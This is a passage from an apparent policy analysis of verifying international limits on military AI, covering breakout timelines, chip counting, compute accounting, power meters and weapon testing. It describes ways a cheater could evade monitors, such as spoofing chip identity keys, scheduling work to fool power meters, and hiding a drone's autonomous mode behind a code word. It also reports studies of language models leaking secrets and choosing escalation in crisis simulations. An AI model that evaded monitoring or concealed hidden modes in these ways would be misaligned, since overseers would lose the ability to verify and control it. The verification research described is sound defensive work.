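An agreement protects a state against breakout only if the rival would need longer to rebuild its military AI than the state needs to notice and respond. An example with invented numbers shows how much the rival's rebuilding time depends on what it has kept. Suppose that training a strong model from scratch takes 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. Suppose also that adapting an existing civilian model to military work takes 1% as much computation, and that the work divides evenly among however many chips the rival has.

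| What the state starts with | Computation needed | Time on 10,000 hidden chips | Time on 100,000 civilian chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| No usable model | 9,000,000 chip-days | 900 days | 90 days |
| A civilian model | 90,000 chip-days | 9 days | About 1 day |

Suppose also that inspectors would notice secret work within 90 days and that the other side would need 60 more days to respond, for example by rebuilding its own systems. A secret return is then dangerous if it takes less than 150 days. A cheater with 10,000 hidden chips but no model would need 900 days, which would give inspectors ample time. With a civilian model, it would finish in nine days, and inspectors might not notice for another eleven weeks.

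If the state leaves the agreement openly, the other side does not need to detect a violation and needs only the 60 days to respond. Training a model from scratch on all 100,000 civilian chips takes 90 days, so the other side has a month to spare. But adapting a civilian model takes about a day, which leaves the other side with almost no protection.

In practice the return would take longer than these figures suggest. Training does not divide perfectly among chips, and armed forces need time to test a new system and learn to use it, though a government that expected war might skip much of the testing. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than any single figure. A state that deletes its military models but keeps good civilian ones gives its rival very little extra time, even if it complies completely.

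### The race to rearm

Schelling argued in a 1962 article on the role of deterrence after total disarmament, and again in 2009, that states which have given up their weapons can still race to rebuild them. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, but the United States invented and used them during the war that followed. It took about five years to build its first two, while a country that has built them before might need only weeks.

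Each government would also suspect the others of having prepared to rearm. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so inspectors would be unlikely to find it without an informant. He thought any responsible government would secure an emergency supply and assume the others had too. When war seemed likely, they would all start building bombs.

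The first state to finish rebuilding would have a few weapons and no opponent able to reply in kind. It could attack the other side's laboratories and stores before they produced anything, or threaten to do so unless the other side let its agents in to dismantle them. Knowing this, each government would want to start early. Schelling expected the United States, Russia, Israel, China and perhaps a dozen others to keep rebuilding plans ready, with lists of one another's nuclear sites to strike. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He did not object to deep cuts, only to eliminating the last weapons, because states with a modest number of well-protected weapons gain little from hurriedly adding a few more, whereas among states with none, the first few could decide a war.

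In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a reply to Schelling, Bollfrass (2009) doubts that plans to rearm would make a first strike irresistible. He adds that states could reach zero nuclear weapons only after their relations had improved a good deal. This answer is reasonable when all the nuclear powers disarm by agreement over many years. It is much weaker when one state demands that a hostile rival disarm now, because their relations have not improved and the disarmed state has strong reason to prepare to rearm.

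Deterrence might also survive disarmament in a weaker form. Schelling considered that former nuclear powers might make it known that they would rearm at once if any other state did. He also imagined an emergency agreement under which all sides would rebuild small deterrent forces, using the inspectors already in place to keep the numbers equal. O'Hanlon (2012), a sceptic but not an opponent of abolition, wants the treaty to include clear rules on how major powers might rearm after a violation. Acton, Ifft and McLaughlin (2011), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, expect nuclear deterrence to keep a vital role for some time after the weapons are gone. In each of these proposals, disarmed states remain safe partly because they can rearm. A demand that also removes the means of rearming would take this protection from the state that complies.

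Military AI could produce a similar race, and a faster one if states kept their civilian models. It is less clear that the winner could stop the others. Data centres are large, and inspectors would have listed their locations, so an attacker would know where to strike. Schelling had a related worry that storing warheads away from their missiles under international supervision, as some had proposed, would give an enemy more points to attack and reveal where some of them were. But a state can copy a model's weights to many places within hours, which it can't do with a warhead. Destroying the largest data centres would probably delay further training without eliminating models that could run elsewhere.

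### Why zero usually needs closer monitoring

Besides rearming openly, a state may cheat while the agreement is in force. Suppose two rivals each hold the agreed limit of 100,000 chips for military work, and one hides 10,000 more. It would gain a 10% advantage, but the other could still defend itself. If the limit were zero, the same 10,000 chips would give the cheater a monopoly.

This difference affects how often inspectors need to catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman treat arming as a choice between some and none, so their model does not compare ceilings directly, although they expect similar results if states could choose among many levels. One can still represent the difference by changing W, the value of having the weapon. In the earlier example W was 6, and the monitor had to detect about 26% of unfinished attempts. Suppose that 6 is the value of a secret gain under a ceiling, and that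 a monopoly under mutual zero is worth 8. The temptation to cheat rises from 0.62 to

**−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 2) = 0.98**

The expected loss from cheating is still 0.306 + 1.224τ, where τ is the chance of detection. Cheating now breaks even when τ is about 0.55. The prize has grown by a third, but inspectors have to detect more than twice as many unfinished attempts.

Total disarmament may also save more than a ceiling, since neither side has to pay for any permitted weapons. A cheater would then have more to lose, and the required detection rate would fall. But the surplus that the agreement saves would have to rise from 1.7 to about 2.7 to bring the rate back to 26%. This could happen with a very expensive weapon, but it seems less likely with military AI if states would buy most of the chips for civilian purposes anyway.

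A requirement of 55% is still far below certainty, which is consistent with what specialists have long said about disarmament. Melman thought inspectors could never guarantee perfect compliance and did not need to. The Stimson Center (1997), a research institute in Washington, reached a similar conclusion about abolishing nuclear weapons. Inspectors could not confirm that no state had hidden a few devices, but they might reduce the doubt enough for governments to accept the remaining risk in return for the benefits. Whether the risk was small enough would be a political judgement.

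The calculation also assumes that the cheater has not yet built the weapon. A state that hid some weapons before signing could pass every later inspection of its factories. This is a particular problem under total disarmament, where a small hidden stock matters most. For AI, chips that a state bought before an agreement would create the same problem.

### When only one side disarms

The result changes if the demanding side disarms its rival but keeps its own 100,000 chips. The rival's 10,000 hidden chips are then outnumbered ten to one, so it gains much less by cheating. Disarming only the rival can therefore be safer for the demanding side than mutual disarmament, and may need less inspection. It is more dangerous for the rival, which, if it complies, has no chips against the other side's 100,000 and must trust that side not to exploit the difference. This gives the rival a strong reason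 to hide some chips.

The demanding side has an advantage only if relative numbers decide the outcome, and with AI they might not. Suppose 10,000 chips could run a model that could disable an opponent's command networks within an hour. The demanding side's larger stock would then protect it only through the threat of retaliation, and it would need inspectors who could find even a small violation. A ceiling of 100,000 chips would be no safer, because it would allow each side ten times the number needed for such an attack.

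The usefulness of a nuclear arsenal depends largely on what the other side has. Ten bombs could decide a war against a state with none, but they would be far less useful against one with 200 well-protected missiles. Military AI might work the same way if each side's systems could defend against the other's or survive to retaliate. But if a small capability could defeat a much larger one, neither a ceiling nor the demanding side's own arsenal would offer much safety. The argument for total disarmament is strongest in that case, but that is also when nearly perfect inspection is most needed.

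### Wiesner's curve

The idea that deeper cuts require more inspection goes back to Jerome Wiesner, an electronics researcher who advised the White House on science. In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*, he argued that better inspection lets two nuclear powers live safely with smaller forces. An agreement that allows each side many missiles can work despite some doubt about a few hidden ones, but an agreement that outlaws missiles needs much more assurance. Specialists call this relation the Wiesner curve, which shows the required inspection rising as the permitted force shrinks and reaching its highest level near zero.

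Wiesner gave the example of two sides that each keep 200 missiles in concrete shelters. He estimated that an attacker whose missiles had a median accuracy of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. The agreement would allow it only 200, so it would have to build about 800 more in secret. Inspections wouldn't need to be very intensive to detect a build-up of that size.

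Inspectors would need to find only one of the 800 hidden missiles to prove the violation. Suppose, for simplicity, that they have a 1% chance of finding any particular missile, independently of the others. Their chance of finding at least one of n missiles is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten missiles and above 99.9% for 800. The same inspection would therefore almost certainly expose a violation large enough to threaten a force of 200, but would probably miss one large enough to dominate a disarmed opponent.

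Wiesner also had a practical reason for keeping some missiles. If inspectors relied only on physical evidence of past production, he reported, their estimate of existing nuclear stocks could be wrong by the equivalent of 50 to 500 large weapons. He therefore wanted each side to keep a small nuclear force until confidence in inspection had grown. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* states this principle as a rule for choosing the ceiling, which should be high enough that only a violation too large to hide could overwhelm it. For chips, this would mean estimating how many a state could hide and choosing a ceiling several times higher. If the uncertainty were 10,000 chips, it would be only a tenth of a ceiling of 100,000, but under a ceiling of 5,000 each side would wonder whether the other had three times the permitted number.

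The curve allows states to start with a high ceiling and lower it gradually. In Wiesner's plan, each side might start with 100 to 400 large nuclear weapons and modest inspection. The numbers would fall as inspectors gained experience, and states would eliminate the last weapons only after building an international security force. To settle who should act first, he drew on a scheme by the lawyer Louis Sohn. Inspectors would at first search only part of each country, choosing the area unpredictably, and the share open to them would grow as disarmament advanced. The West could then disarm without relying on trust, while the Soviet Union avoided exposing everything to a West that was still armed.

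Wiesner warned that his missile estimates were very sensitive to assumptions about accuracy, and that an effective defence against missiles would upset the balance. A ceiling on chips has a similar weakness. If one side finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip, its 100,000 chips will do as much as 200,000 did before, without any violation. The parties would have to revise the ceiling as software improved, and each would have reason to conceal its own progress. A true zero avoids this, because a side with no chips gains nothing from using chips more efficiently.

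### Why a ban can be easier to police

Under a ban, inspectors don't have to count weapons. A satellite picture of one missile on a lorry proves a violation if missiles are banned, but not if each side is allowed 200, because the missile may be one of those. A ban also removes much of the cover for cheating, because nobody has a legitimate reason to train a crew. Under a ceiling, the legal force needs factories, crews, spare parts and exercises, any of which can also serve a hidden force.

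Wiesner thought that fuller disarmament could make inspection easier. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates proposed a system to warn of an attack without limiting any of the weapons that might be used in it. The system would have needed continuous observation at many places and extremely fast communications, because missiles arrive so quickly. Under complete disarmament, inspectors would have days, weeks or months to respond, and Wiesner thought they would probably need no larger staff. He also expected states to have less to hide once they had disarmed. The dispute between McCloy and Zorin over inspecting the forces each side kept would lose most of its importance if neither side kept any beyond police.

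This complicates the curve but does not refute it. A ban can make violations easier to recognise but also require inspectors to catch a larger share of them. In the worked example, the ceiling needed a detection rate of 26% to hold, and a mutual ban needed 55%. If inspectors could catch 30% of attempts under the ceiling and 50% under the ban, the ceiling would hold and the ban would fail, even though the ban was easier to police. A ban would succeed only if it improved detection enough to offset the greater reward for cheating.

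Under a total ban on an AI system, any example that inspectors found would be evidence of a violation, but only if they could recognise it. They might be able to recognise a distinctive autonomous weapon, if it could not plausibly run any other software. They could not recognise a military model without examining its code. A ban on all advanced chips would make every such chip evidence of a violation, but it would greatly harm civilian users. A ceiling could provide some of the same benefit if permitted chips were registered, because any unregistered chip would be illegal, however many the state was allowed to own.

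## Verifying limits on computing and AI training

Training a frontier model takes so much equipment that a state would struggle to hide it all. Nvidia's H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. The chips also need large buildings and fast links to one another, and only a few companies can manufacture them. The finished model is a file, which is easier to hide, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with the computing hardware, which inspectors can count.

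An agreement could limit how many chips a state owns or how many operations it uses in any one training run. The two are related:

**operations = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds**

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them busy 40% of the time. In 90 days they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Even at full use they could not exceed 7.8 × 10²⁶, so inspectors who know the number of chips can calculate an upper limit on the computing used in any training run during that period without seeing the model.

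For now, governments that set such thresholds have to trust what developers tell them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) attributes this to the lack of any technical method for verifying training.

### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes possible verification methods. The working paper for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that declared models and outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. They would also have to confirm that known data centres did no unreported work, and that nobody has hidden other data centres or scattered collections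 of chips.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence but don't estimate how long each would take to develop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give rough estimates for some methods and expect most of the others to need years of research. The table combines the two assessments.

| Layer | Source of evidence | State of development | Time needed |
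|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a signed record of the work it did | Basic versions on sale, not yet secure enough against a state | Years |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Designs and early research | Under two years for one related device |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signs | Early research and measurements | Years |
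| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Ready to set up | Little |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Precedents in other fields | Little |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other purposes | Little |

Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so with several in place, some could catch violations that others missed. If six independent layers each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a state planning to cheat would prepare for all six. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get around the chips and monitoring devices until research has advanced much further.

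Few people research technical verification. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide work on it, even by some optimistic measures. The May meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, but its subject was broader, and many of them may spend most of their time on other work.

### Declaring chips and checking the list

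Each state would first declare its data centres and the serial number of every AI chip in them. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track the chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also learning to train one model across many sites, so no single site needs to be very large. Chips pass through a narrow supply chain, which inspectors could monitor.

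Inspectors could compare the declaration with manufacturers' records. Suppose manufacturers had shipped 130,000 chips to a country that declared 100,000 and could show that another 10,000 had failed. The country would still have to explain the remaining 20,000. If the country made its own chips, as China does, inspectors would also need access to its factories.

Physical inspection could start immediately. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. This requires no new technology, but a government would have to let a rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

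They would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a state has declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If they check n chips out of N, each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying off their list. With d chips missing, the chance that inspectors pick none of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that chance at 5% gives

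**n ≈ N(1 − 0.05^(1/d))**

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing (d = 1,000, N = 100,000), inspectors need to check about 300 (n), or 0.3%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The number of checks depends mainly on the share of chips missing, so 300 would also be enough for a million chips with 10,000 gone. Smaller violations require far more checks, about 2,950 if 100 of the 100,000 chips were missing and about 25,900 if only ten were.

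Checking chips by serial number works only if the state can't bring in a substitute before the inspectors arrive or copy a serial number onto another chip. One missing chip would also be weak evidence of cheating, since large data centres replace faulty parts all the time. The parties would have to agree how many unexplained missing chips count as a violation.

Inspectors pick every serial number from the state's own list, so they learn nothing about undeclared sites, however many chips they check. If all 100,000 declared chips were in place and another 10,000 were in an unlisted warehouse, inspectors could check every chip on the list without finding anything wrong.

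Inspectors could also locate chips remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A cheater can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies the technique as new to export control but possible with existing technology. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious because each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different device answer in the chip's place.

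### Recording what the chips did

A chip can be used for forbidden work even in its declared location, so inspectors need to know how the operator used it. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of every job and inspectors check the entries. The operator must then show that the remaining unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

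How much computing can safely go unverified depends on what the agreement forbids. In the invented example of breakout, training a new model took 9 million chip-days, which 100,000 chips provide in 90 days. If inspectors verified 95% of those chip-days, 450,000 would remain unverified. That is a twentieth of what a new model needs, but enough to adapt an existing civilian model to military work five times.

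The chips could help keep the register. Nvidia's H100 can run programs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into, and produce a signed record of which program it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as the most relevant existing product but says its use for verification still requires research. The chip would have to resist tampering by a government that could take it apart in its own laboratories. The choice of supplier is also a problem because either China would have to trust records from an American-designed chip or the United States would have to trust records from a Chinese one.

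A separate device might be easier for both sides to trust. One proposal, called FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to save copies of the chip's memory and restrict which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. The device's enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, IFP found that most of the promising verification technologies had still not become working prototypes, which suggests that a lack of money and political interest has slowed the work as much as engineering problems have.

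Power meters reveal less about the work being done, but they also provide weaker evidence. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that power readings could fail to rule out. For Nvidia's A100, an older chip, this was 116% of declared capacity in the worst case. A schedule designed to deceive the meters could hide at least 41%.

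The fraction fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions Kimpson and colleagues considered, when inspectors could also repeat the declared work. If that fraction applied to the 9 million chip-days in the example, about 530,000 could remain hidden. Meters could therefore help inspectors rule out a large new training run, but would be much less useful for detecting whether an old model had been adapted.

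An operator could instead arrange the chips so that large training runs became impractical. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a model that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the equipment, but not any code.

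### Repeating part of the work

Checking the register is harder, because the obvious proof is the code and data themselves, which are exactly what the operator wants to keep secret. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way of delaying and limiting that disclosure. Combined with the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, it would work as follows:

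1. Network taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world calculate a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it.
2. The operator keeps the data, and inspectors receive only the signed hashes.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into a secure facility, and cannot substitute other data without changing the hash.
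4. The facility repeats the work and releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the job matched its description.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which each side supplies computers that it trusts, and the two sets of results have to agree. The two governments therefore don't have to trust the same chips.

Random checks work as well for jobs as for chips. Suppose that the operator divides 9 million chip-days of declared work into 100,000 equal pieces, and that 1,000 of them are false entries that conceal the adaptation of a civilian model. Repeating 300 random pieces would give inspectors a 95% chance of choosing at least one false entry and would take 27,000 chip-days, or 0.3% of the original computation. So little computation would be enough only if repeating a false entry always exposed it.

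Inspectors who rerun an AI computation to check it may get a different result because of ordinary rounding. AI chips add many numbers at once and round the results, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine rounds to whole numbers after every step, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s first gives 1 and a total of 101. If inspectors tolerate such differences, a cheater can blame rounding for a real discrepancy. If they don't, they may accuse an honest operator. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to reproduce results exactly, which would remove that excuse. Its tests used unmodified versions of common software, which makes the result more useful in practice, but they covered finished models rather than training.

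A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to put the data into a shared facility. It is a mathematical proof that a computation followed a rule, and it reveals nothing else about the data. Until recently such proofs seemed far too expensive for large models. Peigné and colleagues claim that their design would add less than 10% to the cost of training, about 100,000 times less than the usual estimate, and that developers could be using it within about 36 months. That date is optimistic, because their plan covers the initial training of one common type of model and lists thirteen unsolved problems.

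### Looking for undeclared sites

These records don't help if the forbidden work takes place at a site the inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers it possible to detect a hidden data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s. It relies on a single analysis of public information, which doesn't establish the smallest site that could be found. The effect of deliberate concealment also needs more study. In the breakout example, 10,000 hidden chips were enough to adapt a civilian model in nine days, and a state could spread that number over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of 5,000 chips could together contribute to a large training run.

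Intelligence agencies would therefore have to search for what the inspectors couldn't see. IFP wants American agencies to use satellite images, heat sensors, spies and records of chip sales to track foreign computing much as they track nuclear material. The agreement could protect some of this monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft US-Chinese treaty under which neither side would interfere with the other's satellites and remote sensors, a promise taken from the treaty that once limited missile defences.

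Whistleblowers could reveal a site that satellites had missed. If each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. Baker and colleagues likewise think that a programme's success depends on how many accomplices it has and how loyal they remain. A state could lower the chance of a report by choosing people it trusted and punishing anyone who talked. AI could lower it further if it took over enough of the work that a secret project needed only a handful of staff.

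### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

An inspected state will want to know what else its rival learns from this evidence. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) hopes that new tools will let governments and companies prove compliance while keeping their secrets. But in *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can reduce the room for an agreement.

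During talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites because seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. It asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Each government based its figure on a political judgement about how much doubt to accept, not on a scientific calculation. Inspections also gave the visitors opportunities to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures as well, so settling on five inspections might not have been enough for a deal. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

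Daley then imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any large training run in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Neither side would have to stop developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. He expects both governments to worry about what the monitoring data might reveal. A rival could work out from a series of apparently harmless reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chip supply is. It could also keep the data and analyse them again with better AI years later.

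Daley describes a feedback loop in verification. A government worried about exposing secrets would release less data, which would leave its rival less certain that it was complying. Better software could extract more evidence from the data it did release, but would probably extract more secrets too. Opponents of the agreement at home could use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would worry the inspected government even more.

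This could happen in the earlier example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, where an agreement could survive only if inspection raised the monitor's conflict value to no more than about 7.3. Suppose existing software catches 40% of attempts to cheat and raises the value to 7, which allows a deal. If new software caught 90% but raised the value to 7.5, the agreement would fail, even though cheating had become much riskier.

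The test-ban debate also shows how opponents of a limit can use a real uncertainty against it. A country could muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents assumed the best conditions for a cheater and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason to reject a ban, while supporters emphasised how difficult the deception would be. Governments could argue in the same way about whether monitors would notice an undeclared training run. Better instruments might narrow the dispute, but governments would still have to decide how large a run they were willing to miss.

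Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other information. Daley also wants independent experts to test claims about evasion under conditions both sides have agreed on in advance. The details could remain secret, but the experts would publish their conclusions and how uncertain they were. This would make it harder for opponents of the agreement to present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw.

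Both kinds of test should start before governments commit to negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the later comprehensive test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

There are some precedents for inspections that give only a narrow answer. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors used a radiation detector to tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons they emitted, with little disruption to the base. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. For AI, Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced information leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He does not think it proves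 that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a hostile state.

IFP describes another possibility, an AI inspector that both sides trust. It would read confidential files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of what it had read. However, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a language model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless answers contain some information about it. The researchers trained an attacking model that recovered complete Social Security numbers from software agents running on the commercial models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI inspector limited to a single yes or no would leak far less, at most one bit of information, but a thousand well-chosen questions could still reveal a good deal.

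Daley's loop is plausible but untested, because no AI agreement exists. It can be partly avoided by running the software inside a sealed facility that releases only an agreed answer, so that a rival need not learn more when the software improves. Satellites and spies, the main means of finding undeclared sites, offer no such protection. The loop is therefore likely to be strongest in the search for hidden data centres, where sealed facilities and zero-knowledge proofs can help least.

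### Does compute still indicate capability?

Even perfect records of computing would reassure a rival only if they showed something about what the resulting models could do. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy" for risk. It is not always one, partly because engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

Suppose such improvements halve the computation needed each year. After three years, a state could train the model that once took 100,000 chips for 90 days on 12,500 chips in the same time. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could train it in 112 days instead of 900. In the breakout example, the other side needed 150 days to detect secret work and respond, so the hidden site would become fast enough to be dangerous in under three years.

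A model can also become more capable after training. Reasoning models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without a new training run. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a particular computer network on each independent attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Counting the operations used in training would not reveal this increase.

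The agreement could also limit the computation that states use to run models. This would affect far more civilian activity, and Scher and Thiergart's slow links between groups of chips would no longer be enough, since they are meant to let models run without interference. Another option is to restrict research that makes training more efficient, but this would probably be harder to monitor because the research can be done on far fewer chips than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify such restrictions and notes that research on verification could also guide evaders.

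Testing models directly would avoid the need to use compute as a proxy, but inspectors would have to be sure that they had the right model and that their tests revealed what it could do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), an update of its survey by Scher and Thiergart, says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Compute is easier to measure, which is the best reason to keep using it while the tests improve.

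Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that counting and capping does not suit a general-purpose technology. This is a strong objection to a treaty that is supposed to limit military AI by counting chips, because the count can't show whether a model plans deliveries or air strikes. The objection is weaker against an agreement meant only to give warning of very large training runs. Those still require many chips and a lot of power, so monitors have a reasonable chance of noticing them before the model is finished.

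Much military software, such as a program that recognises tanks in drone pictures, needs far less computing power than a frontier model. Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude small-scale computing from their verification system. A limit on such software would have to apply to the weapon that carries it or to how soldiers use it.

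## Verifying limits on weapons and their use

An inspector can count armed drones, measure their wings and weigh their warheads, but these checks don't show whether a person approves each attack. Of two drones with the same camera, radio and computer, one may send a picture to its operator and wait for permission to attack, while the other attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank. The damage doesn't show this either, because a burnt-out tank looks the same whether a person or a program chose it. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

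The owner can also change a weapon's software after the inspector leaves. An air force could update a hundred drones overnight, whereas building another hundred missiles takes a factory and many months. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that states could respond by inspecting the software itself, limiting physical features that are hard to change, regulating behaviour that others can observe, or restricting the chips. Restricting chips again involves monitoring data centres, while the other three options concern the weapon or its use.

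### Weapons an inspector can count

The simplest rule to check is a ban on a visible type of weapon, whatever software it runs. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all armed small drones, including those with a human pilot, so inspectors would not need to read any code. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones, because a rival could see a missile more easily than it could check the warhead.

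The disadvantage is that states would also lose weapons that nobody objected to. Many armies now rely on small piloted drones and would be reluctant to give them up. A soldier can turn a civilian drone into a weapon by fastening a grenade to it. Such a ban would be easier to police for large armed aircraft or ground vehicles, which have fewer civilian lookalikes.

A limit on numbers, range or payload leaves the weapon legal. Inspectors can check serial numbers, weigh warheads and estimate maximum range from the size of the fuel tank. If a state may keep 500 long-range drones, it could secretly make them all autonomous overnight, but it would still have only 500. The hardware limit therefore caps what a software change can achieve, provided the state has no undeclared drones. The parties would have to set the number low enough to tolerate every permitted drone becoming autonomous.

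Lamberth and Scharre use uncrewed warships to illustrate rules on observable behaviour. States could require these ships to behave in certain ways near other vessels and to signal clearly before using force. Another navy could record a violation on its own radar, whatever algorithm steered the ship, but only after the violation had occurred.

### Looking inside the weapon

Inspecting software could give earlier warning, but the trade-off between transparency and security is severe. An enemy who learned how a drone's code recognises tanks could work out how to disguise them. Lamberth and Scharre hoped that future tools might verify a program's behaviour without revealing private information about it. Researchers have since designed such checks for data centres, where inspectors can tap fixed cables and rerun some of the computation in a sealed facility. These checks would be hard to apply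 to a drone, which moves about and may be destroyed on its first mission.

To deal with updates, inspectors could fit each weapon with a device that alerts them when the weapon's software changes. This would require permanent access to the weapon, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that inspectors might mistake an ordinary improvement on the eve of a conflict for preparation to break the agreement. Alternatively, the manufacturer could put the permitted program into read-only memory or build it into a special-purpose chip. The owner would then have to replace hardware to change the weapon's behaviour, which inspectors would be more likely to notice. But armies would dislike a drone whose software they could not update when an enemy found a new way to jam it.

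Inspectors of military AI have no equivalent of the neutron detector that distinguished two types of missile under the 1987 treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by two researchers at an American national laboratory, identifies the missiles as the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. The paper calls them externally identical, citing a 1993 account by McNeilly and Rothstein, but notes that their warheads were arranged differently. A software update can change an AI system after it is inspected, but could not have changed the missiles' neutron readings.

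Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The paper therefore urges AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control by helping to define the forbidden capabilities, work out which weights, code, training data and logs states could share, and develop safeguards that resist tampering. It also suggests limiting the computing power of military systems, on the hypothesis that computing power indicates risk more reliably in these systems than in AI generally. Nobody has yet tested this hypothesis, and many targeting programs need little computing power.

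Until such tools exist, inspectors could run supervised tests of the weapon. They might present a drone with 300 targets, withhold permission to attack each time, and see whether it attacks anyway. If it never does, they can be 95% confident that it would attack without permission in fewer than about 1% of similar cases. But a drone that attacked without permission once in 1,000 trials on average would have a 74% chance of passing this test, and inspectors would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of detecting the fault.

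Rare behaviour matters with language models too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a 2024 experiment in which five models played military and political leaders in simulated crises. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar problems. Simulated crises are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real command post. According to the United Nations transcript of one session on autonomous weapons, a delegation asked that the draft call for "realistic" simulations. These would help an honest owner find faults, but would not expose an owner who had hidden an autonomous mode behind a code word that inspectors did not know.

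### Autonomous nuclear launch

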